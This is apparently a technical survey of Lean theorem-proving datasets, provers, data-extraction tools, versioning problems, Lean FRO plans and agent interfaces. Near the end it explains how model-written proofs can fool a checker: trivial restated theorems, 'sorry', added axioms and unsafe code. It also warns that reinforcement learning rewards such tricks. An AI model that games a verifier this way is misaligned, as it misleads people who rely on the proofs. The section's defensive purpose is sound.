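Yang and colleagues used LeanDojo to turn Mathlib into a benchmark of 98,734 theorems, with 217,776 tactics and 130,262 premises. About 59 per cent of the tactics use at least one premise, and those that do use an average of 2.13. A later version for Lean 4 has 102,514 theorems.

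The LeanDojo benchmark sets aside 2,000 theorems for testing and 2,000 for validation. The first split chooses them at random, which makes a prover look better than it is, because Mathlib often states several similar theorems in a row. For example, two neighbouring theorems about quaternions both have the proof `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can prove the second by repeating the memorised proof. The benchmark therefore has a second split, called novel premises, in which every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. Both quaternion theorems use `conj_mul`, so if one is in the training set, the other must be too.

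The benchmark came with a prover, ReProver, which looks up premises before it proposes a tactic. One neural network turns the current goal *s* and each available premise *p* into vectors *f*(*s*) and *f*(*p*), and ReProver ranks the premises by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

sim(*s*, *p*) = *f*(*s*) · *f*(*p*) / (‖*f*(*s*)‖ ‖*f*(*p*)‖)

A second network takes the goal and the highest-ranked premises as input and generates the tactic. Only 10 to 15 premises fit into its input. Training took five days on one GPU. The table shows the percentage of test theorems that each method proved in one attempt of up to ten minutes.

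| Method | Random split | Novel premises |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2 | 26.3 |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 proposing tactics | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| `tidy`, a tactic without machine learning | 23.8 | 5.3 |

These scores are now of historical interest, but they show how much the choice of test theorems matters. ReProver's score fell by about half on the novel-premises split. Memorisation can't explain the whole drop, because `tidy` is not trained and its score fell by more than three-quarters. The theorems in this split must also be harder, probably in part because the random split includes theorems whose proofs need no premises. Retrieval added 3.6 percentage points on the random split and 3.1 on the novel-premises split, so it helped with unfamiliar premises but did not narrow the gap between the splits.

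### From tactic records to proof trees

Pantograph produces its records by running Lean on a file and intercepting the compiler's state. It also reports where each command starts and ends, so a developer can collect the comments around a proof and use them to train a model to translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Pantograph can also export the finished proof as a single expression, for models that predict the whole proof at once.

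LeanDojo and Pantograph keep each tactic as its author wrote it. A single `cases` tactic can contain the proofs of all its branches and span ten lines, which is a lot for a model to predict in one step. The proof state before a tactic may also list several goals when the tactic works on only one. Kripner and colleagues broke proofs into smaller steps to build the LeanTree dataset.

Their program first works out which goal each tactic acted on, using a parser from Paperproof, a tool that draws Lean proofs as diagrams. It then simplifies the tactics. For example, it splits the quaternion proof `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]` into two rewrites. If a tactic contains another tactic proof, the program moves the inner proof to a new goal. When it splits up a `cases` tactic, it sometimes has to add a step that the author didn't write, because later tactics refer to a variable that the original `cases`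 had named. Finally, the program rejoins goals that share a metavariable and runs the whole tree in the REPL, discarding the tree if any branch fails.

The LeanTree dataset contains 74,706 proofs from Mathlib and 26,201 written by DeepSeek-Prover-V1. The program could not convert 23.0 per cent of Mathlib's tactic proofs, compared with 4.7 per cent of the model's. In Mathlib, 28.6 per cent of the failures came from `calc` and `conv`, which change the structure of a proof. A model trained only on LeanTree will therefore see too few proofs that use `calc` or `conv`.

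Each node of a tree also records the size and depth of the proof below it. Developers can use these numbers to train a critic, a model that estimates how much work a goal still needs. A search program can then use the critic to try the most promising goals first.

### The premises that `simp` uses

The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal by applying theorems that library authors have marked for this purpose. The person writing the proof does not have to name any of them:

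```lean
example (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by simp
example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by simp
```

LeanDojo records the premises that a tactic names, so it finds none here. The finished proof of the first statement, however, contains `Nat.zero_add`, the theorem that 0 + *n* = *n*, because `simp` applied it. For the second statement `simp` applies `Nat.add_zero`, but this theorem is absent from the finished proof too. Lean defines addition in such a way that *n* + 0 computes to *n*, and the kernel accepts that without a theorem. The variant `simp?` prints the theorems that `simp` used, so "the premises of a proof" can mean three different lists:

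| Where a tool looks | 0 + *n* = *n* | *n* + 0 = *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | none | none |
| Finished proof | `Nat.zero_add` and basic facts about equality | basic facts about equality |
| Output of `simp?` | `Nat.zero_add` | `Nat.add_zero` |

The empty list is adequate for a model that writes the next tactic, since the model only has to write `simp`. It is inadequate for a hammer, because the external prover that a hammer calls may need a theorem that `simp` would have found automatically. A hammer is a tool that closes small goals by selecting premises, sending them with the goal to an external automatic prover, and turning the result back into a Lean proof.

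In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) built such a tool, LeanHammer, and extracted training data for it. They collect every theorem in the finished proof and add any theorem or definition that the proof's author named in a call to `simp` or `rw`, because those can disappear from the finished proof, as `Nat.add_zero` does in the example above. The method still misses `Nat.add_zero` there because nobody named it. They also remove 479 basic logical theorems that are never useful to the hammer. For one short proof in algebraic geometry, this leaves four premises, only one of which is named in the source.

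Because a hammer has to finish a goal, Zhu and colleagues pair each goal with all the premises in the theorem's proof, not just those in the next tactic. Their data averages 12.45 premises per goal. In early experiments, they got worse results when they kept only the premises needed from that goal onward. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization*, take premises from one tactic at a time but pair them with the state after the tactic as well as the state before. They reason that the new state will contain patterns from the premise's conclusion.

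Zhu and colleagues tested their extraction method by training the same selector on simpler data. The share of 500 validation theorems that LeanHammer proved fell from 34.6 to 33.1 per cent, a difference of about eight theorems. The share of correct premises that appeared in the selector's top 32 fell from 71.9 to 66.8 per cent. The simpler data differed in three ways: statements were in Lean's usual notation, the basic logical theorems were kept, and premises were not collected from `simp` and `rw` calls. The third difference seems to have removed the theorems that proof writers named in those calls but kept the unnamed ones that `simp` used. The test therefore supports the method as a whole but does not show how much the unnamed premises contribute.

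LeanHammer proved 30.1 per cent of the test theorems with the group's largest selector and 12.0 per cent with a retrained version of ReProver's selector. The two selectors also use different training methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the silent premises either.

### Records of whole declarations

Some training uses whole theorems and definitions, which Lean calls declarations, rather than individual proof steps. *jixia*, a tool from BICMR, a mathematics institute at Peking University, analyses one file at a time and writes separate outputs for the file's declarations, the references between them after elaboration, its tactics, and the proof state at the start of each line. Because it does not change the file, Lean can reuse more of Mathlib's compiled files. Like the REPL, it must use the project's exact Lean version.

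The reference data is also useful outside machine learning. Brasca (2024, *jixia*) wanted to find declarations that a project's final theorem never uses, and one of the tool's developers suggested following the references from that theorem and matching the results to the source by full name.

AXLE's tool for this, `extract_decls`, returns each declaration as code that compiles on its own, including everything in the file that it depends on. Xin and colleagues describe three lists of dependencies for each declaration: those in its statement, those in its elaborated body, and those named in the source. For the first `simp` example, `Nat.zero_add` would be in the second list but not the third. Having separate lists lets a developer choose the definition of "premise" that suits the model. The tool also reports proof length and tactic counts, which help filter a dataset.

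According to its *Changelog* (2026), Axiom Math released `extract_decls` in April 2026 and, in July, a tool that returns the proof state at the end of every line. The July tool gives less detail than a list of tactic records because a line can contain several tactics. The July release also lets `extract_decls` replace every theorem's proof with `sorry` before elaboration. This is much faster but loses information about the proofs, so it suits developers who need only the statements.

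### Choosing a record for training

| What the model learns to do | Suitable record | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the next tactic | goal and tactic | LeanDojo, Pantograph, LeanTree |
| Estimate how far a goal is from a proof | proof tree with sizes and depths | LeanTree |
| Find premises for the next tactic | goal and the premises the tactic names | LeanDojo |
| Find premises for a hammer | goal and all premises in the proof | LeanHammer's extractor |
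| Write a whole proof | statement, proof and the definitions they need | AXLE, jixia |
| Translate ordinary mathematics into Lean | declarations with their comments | Pantograph |

For reinforcement learning on whole proofs, a developer needs only theorem statements, because Lean checks the proofs the model writes. AXLE's `theorem2sorry` prepares them by replacing finished proofs with `sorry`.

Proof data extracted from a library like Mathlib contains only the steps that worked. Yang and colleagues point out that without the failed attempts, a proof's tactics can be hard to learn from, and that human proofs are scarce compared with the data language models usually train on. Earlier provers had added to their training data by searching for new proofs and training on the successful ones. This requires an interface that can run proofs as well as a tool that extracts them, and LeanDojo, Pantograph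 and LeanTree each provide both.

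## Lean's frequent releases and the Lean FRO's plans for AI users

A tool that runs or traces proofs has to match the project's version of Lean, and a new version appears about once a month. In *The State of Lean*, De Moura (2026) counts 12 releases in 2025, from 4.15 to 4.26. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists 208 changes in that release alone. It identifies a new default in how Lean decides whether types match as the change most likely to cause trouble when people upgrade existing code.

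### Why a new release can break a tool

The REPL and Pantograph call functions inside Lean that most users never see. If Lean's developers rename or change one of these functions, a tool that calls it may no longer compile, even if existing proofs still work.

Compiled files cause a similar problem, because a tool built with one version of Lean may be unable to load files compiled with another. In the forum's *Pantograph* thread in December 2024, RexWang reported errors when using a copy of Pantograph built with Lean 4.12 to trace a project on 4.11 and 4.13. Leni Aniva confirmed that Pantograph could only trace files from the Lean version it was built with.

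Trained models also depend on particular versions of Lean and Mathlib. A model learns the theorem names and tactics in its training data, so if Mathlib later renames a theorem, the model may keep using the old name. AXLE's `repair_proofs` tool fixes one such problem, proofs that set an option Lean no longer has.

Jason Rute warned Aniva in the same thread that an outdated tool soon loses its users. Rute had worked on Graph2Tac, a prover for the proof assistant Coq that was tied to Coq 8.11. By late 2024 Coq had reached 8.20, and new papers on AI for Coq could not compare their results with Graph2Tac's. Nobody used Graph2Tac as a tool either, though Rute said there may have been other reasons for that.

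### How developers keep up

The REPL's maintainers publish a version for each Lean release and for most release candidates. In June 2026, Reservoir, Lean's package registry, listed 55 versions of the REPL. Seven were for release candidates of Lean 4.29.0 and one was for its final release, all within six weeks. These updates are part of Lean's release procedure. According to Lean's *Releasing a stable version*, the release team moves selected other projects to each new stable version. Kim Morrison told Aniva that this approach was "far from ideal" but the best available at the time.

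Morrison advised Aniva to publish a Pantograph version for every stable Lean release. Aniva preferred to adapt new features to older Lean versions when users asked for them, and Pantograph's *Introduction* still describes this policy. As the Pantograph paper says, each update takes a lot of work. Reservoir's release dates show how far Pantograph runs behind the REPL:

| Lean version | REPL | Pantograph |
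|---|---|---|
| 4.26.0 | 13 December 2025 | 9 February 2026 |
| 4.27.0 | 24 January 2026 | 24 February 2026 |
| 4.28.0 | 16 February 2026 | 4 April 2026 |
| 4.29 | 31 March 2026 (4.29.0) | 26 April 2026 (4.29.1) |

Pantograph supports a new Lean release 26 to 58 days after it comes out, and Reservoir reports that the Pantograph version for Lean 4.28.0 failed to build. A developer who needs Pantograph therefore has to stay a Lean release or two behind.

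LeanInteract brings new REPL features to old versions of Lean. When Auguste Poiroux announced it in Ünsal's thread in April 2025, it supported every version from 4.7.0-rc1 to 4.19.0-rc2. The REPL's tactic mode had been accepting false proofs, and Poiroux had already added that day's fix to all of these versions. By October 2025, LeanInteract's documentation gave the range as 4.8.0-rc1 to 4.25.0-rc2. Poiroux maintains a separate copy of the REPL to support these versions and has to update it constantly. LeanInteract's changelog has releases on 14 and 15 August 2025 whose only listed change is support for new Lean versions.

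AXLE's operators do this work for their users. Each request specifies an environment, which pairs a Lean version with a copy of Mathlib, and the service runs several environments at once. A developer can test an older model with the version of Mathlib it was trained on, or check whether a proof works in several versions. Xin and colleagues say the public service covers a range of recent releases and that users can request other environments, which Axiom Math has to build in advance.

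Version problems can also be hard to diagnose. Agrawal (2025), in *Large scale verification with latest lean version (v4.24)*, reported that the REPL, Kimina Lean Server and LeanInteract all failed with the latest Lean. Morrison replied that the REPL's tests passed on that version, and Agrawal then traced the problem to a faulty build of the REPL. De Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, mentions that version issues with Lean 4.29.0 also confused Anthropic's Claude while it was preparing his slides.

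De Moura has said that 2026 will be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library. This should help trained models and old proofs, but it may help the REPL and Pantograph less, because the commitment doesn't mention the internal functions they call.

### Who maintains the tools

Most of these tools do not belong to the Lean FRO. The REPL is in the Lean community's GitHub organisation, although its maintainer, Morrison, worked for the FRO. LeanInteract is Poiroux's project, and AXLE belongs to Axiom Math. Pantograph now has a repository in the FRO's GitHub organisation, but Reservoir lists it as a mirror, a copy of a repository kept elsewhere. The FRO does not appear to have taken over Pantograph's development.

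In October 2024, Rute complained in Ünsal's thread that "the Lean organization hasn't put a lot of effort into standardizing this". He wished that researchers would share what they used and contribute more of it to common tools. Ünsal thought it would be very valuable for the FRO to work on a standard interface, which the FRO had promised a year earlier.

### What the Lean FRO promised AI users

In the machine learning section of its first roadmap, for August 2023 to July 2024, the Lean FRO promised tools for extracting data, a REPL and training environment for outside programs, and a common interface for services such as tactic suggestions and premise selection. Morrison was to lead the work, starting with the REPL and data extraction and adding the common interface later.

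In its second roadmap, the Lean FRO no longer mentioned a common interface. It planned instead to support AI companies and researchers as partners. Its priorities were a chat assistant for the editor VS Code, help with expanding the search engine Moogle, and datasets for the AI company Mistral and others. The third roadmap, for August 2025 to July 2026, had no section on AI. The closest thing in it to a new interface was a promise of sample code for connecting Lean to C, Rust and Python.

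In March 2026, before that third year ended, de Moura described an experiment in which ten Claude agents spent a weekend writing a small programming language in Lean, with 52 theorems and no `sorry`. He wrote none of the code. He found the agents' feedback on Lean more precise than human users' feedback, and concluded that the FRO should change direction and optimise Lean for AI as well as for people. His list of improvements included faster startup, error messages with structured data that a program can read, and links from those messages to the documentation.

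The current roadmap covers only September 2026 to February 2027, because the Lean FRO thinks the field is changing too quickly to plan a year ahead. It gives AI users much more attention. The FRO plans to make Lean Beam, an interface for AI agents, part of the standard Lean distribution. It also wants better documentation and error messages for agents that use Lean's automation tactics. It has decided not to build a debugger for now, partly because agents are already good at finding bugs.

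For Python users, the FRO is developing Nerodia, a library for writing Python modules in Lean. This example is adapted from Nerodia's documentation:

```lean
@[py_module_fn "product_as_text"]
def productAsText (m n : Nat) : String :=
  toString (m * n)
```

Once the module is built, a Python program can call `product_as_text(5, 20)` and get the text `100`. Nerodia converts the numbers and the result between Python and Lean. To replace the REPL with Nerodia, a developer would still have to write the Lean code that loads Mathlib and runs a proof, but that code could then run inside the Python program, with no JSON messages to a separate process.

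The FRO also plans to continue working on downstream regression testing, which checks whether a change breaks or slows the projects that depend on the changed code. If these tests covered tools like Pantograph, the tools' developers could learn about a problem before a release. In its roadmap, the FRO says that Lean projects will be able to use the tests, but it does not name specific projects.

| Project | Available by November 2026 | Promised by February 2027 |
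|---|---|---|
| Lean Beam | a preview that users install separately | a stable version that comes with Lean |
| Nerodia | a public proof of concept with few features | the supported way to call Lean from Python |
| Downstream regression testing | work in progress | tests for Lean's core libraries and other projects |
| Comparator, a strict proof checker | a separate program | part of the Lean distribution |
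| `lake check`, a command for rechecking a project | nothing yet | a standard Lean command |

The last column lists plans, and the common interface in the first roadmap is a reason to be cautious about them. This time, though, Beam, Nerodia and Comparator already exist.

### Lean Beam and lean-lsp-mcp

Lean Beam gives agents access to Lean's language server. The agent sends a request to a local program called a broker, either from the command line or through MCP. The broker manages one or more language servers, each with a Beam plugin, and passes the request to one of them.

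Beam's main feature lets an agent try a command or tactic at a chosen position in a saved file without changing the file. Suppose that the file contains this unfinished theorem:

```lean
theorem my_add_comm (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  sorry
```

The agent can ask Beam to run `rfl` and `omega` (a tactic for integer arithmetic) at the `sorry` simultaneously. `rfl` fails and `omega` succeeds, but the file still contains `sorry` until the agent edits it. Without Beam, the agent would have to edit the file for each attempt, or copy the theorem into a temporary file and run Lean on that.

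The command `sync` updates Lean's view of the file after an edit, `todo` lists errors, unfinished proofs and suggested fixes, and `save` stores the current state as an `.olean` file. Lean Beam's documentation recommends these saved files for work in progress, but tells users to build the whole project from scratch for the final check.

Lean Beam began as a personal project, and an earlier README called it experimental and "not an official Lean FRO product". It is now in the FRO's GitHub organisation, and the current documentation describes it as a preview that will eventually come with Lean. Reservoir dates version 0.1.0 to July 2026 and version 0.2.0 to October. Beam's commands may still change, and its developers fully test it only with specified Lean versions.

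Oliver Dressler's lean-lsp-mcp also connects agents to the language server through MCP. Dressler (2026) says it aims to give agents the same feedback that people get in an editor. Agents can use it to read errors and goals or to try several tactics. It also connects to theorem search services, including Loogle and LeanHammer's premise selector, a feature that Beam's documentation does not list. Several research systems use lean-lsp-mcp, including Numina-Lean-Agent and Ax-Prover.

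Beam adds its own plugin to Lean's language server, which allows closer integration but gives its developers more to update when Lean changes. Dressler's tool starts the project's own language server, so the server normally matches the project's Lean version. The tool can try tactics about five times faster through the REPL, but the user then has to install the REPL version for the project's Lean release. Dressler's tool is still in beta, and its documentation includes a warning that the tool gives agents access to local files.

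### Whether agents still need special tools

The FRO calls Beam "strategically important" and reports that customers have asked for agent tools to come with Lean. By 20 November 2026, however, the mathematicians Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor considered special workflows, skills (written instructions for agents) and MCP "largely unnecessary" for translating papers into Lean with AI. They had needed all three when they began translating their own papers in February and March of that year. Their paper, *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, provides a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs no background results missing from Mathlib, but still discusses skills as a way to improve the results.

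The guide is for mathematicians who want to verify a particular result and don't need polished code. They may not care if an agent spends an extra hour running Lean from the command line, but a company running thousands of agents probably would. The earlier LeanProbe test fits this explanation, because GPT-5.5 finished every project without the tool but usually made more calls. The main argument for tools like Beam is therefore that they could save time and money, but neither the FRO nor Dressler has published a test measuring how much. Including Beam with Lean would also remove some of the setup that the guide treats as worth avoiding.

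### Checking a proof against a fixed statement

Whatever tool an agent uses, a file that compiles may not prove what the user asked for. Suppose that the task is to prove `x + y = y + x` for all natural numbers, and a model returns this:

```lean
theorem my_add_comm (x : Nat) : x + x = x + x := by rfl
```

Lean accepts a theorem that has the right name but a trivial statement. A file can also compile because it contains `sorry` or because the model added an axiom that assumes the result. These failures matter particularly in reinforcement learning, where a model rewarded for such files will learn to produce more of them.

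A strict checker avoids this by taking two files, one with the required statement and one with the model's proof. AXLE's `verify_proof` accepts the proof only if its statement matches the required one, it contains no `sorry`, and it uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones. It also rejects code marked as unsafe, which can bypass the kernel.

According to de Moura, Comparator, the FRO's strict checker, builds the two files in sandboxes so that the proof cannot alter trusted files. It then exports both in a form that a kernel can check, compares the statements and checks the axioms. It can use nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, as well as Lean's own kernel. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in the other.

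Xin and colleagues compared these two checkers with a third, SafeVerify, on 1,000 requests that users had sent to AXLE. They ran four checks at a time on a machine with 16 virtual CPUs, with a limit of ten minutes per check.

| Checker | Median time | Proofs per second | Finished within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 99.9% |
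| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 93.8% |

At these rates, 1,000 proofs take about 39 minutes with AXLE and nearly 11 hours with Comparator. AXLE is faster mainly because it keeps Mathlib loaded and assumes that everything in the environment has already passed Lean's normal checks. Comparator and SafeVerify reload the imports for every request, recheck the declarations, and have further safeguards against code written to deceive the checker. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately write a false proof that AXLE accepts, and recommend the slower tools for untrusted code.

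AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished, but 880 of these were proofs that both rejected. The most serious error is accepting a false proof, and only the 58 proofs that both accepted provide evidence about how often AXLE does this. If one in a hundred of AXLE's acceptances were wrong, a sample of 58 would more likely than not contain no wrong ones. SafeVerify disagreed with AXLE on seven requests, all valid proofs that SafeVerify rejected because of how Lean names private theorems.

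The results support using a fast checker during search and a strict one for the final proof. Reinforcement learning also needs a fast checker, but training rewards a model for any trick that gets past the checker, so developers would be wise to recheck a sample of accepted proofs with Comparator.

The FRO wants to make strict checking routine. Its planned command `lake check` will export a whole project and recheck it with Lean's kernel. Users will be able to choose another kernel, or add `--paranoid` to run every kernel that comes with Lean. The FRO also plans an optional mode in which the ordinary build command, `lake build`, skips the kernel. A program that uses this mode and accepts proofs whenever the build succeeds would accept unchecked proofs, so it will also need to run `lake check`.

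Comparator still relies on a person to get the required statement right. Liehr and colleagues therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised by asking a language model for two versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to tell which was correct.
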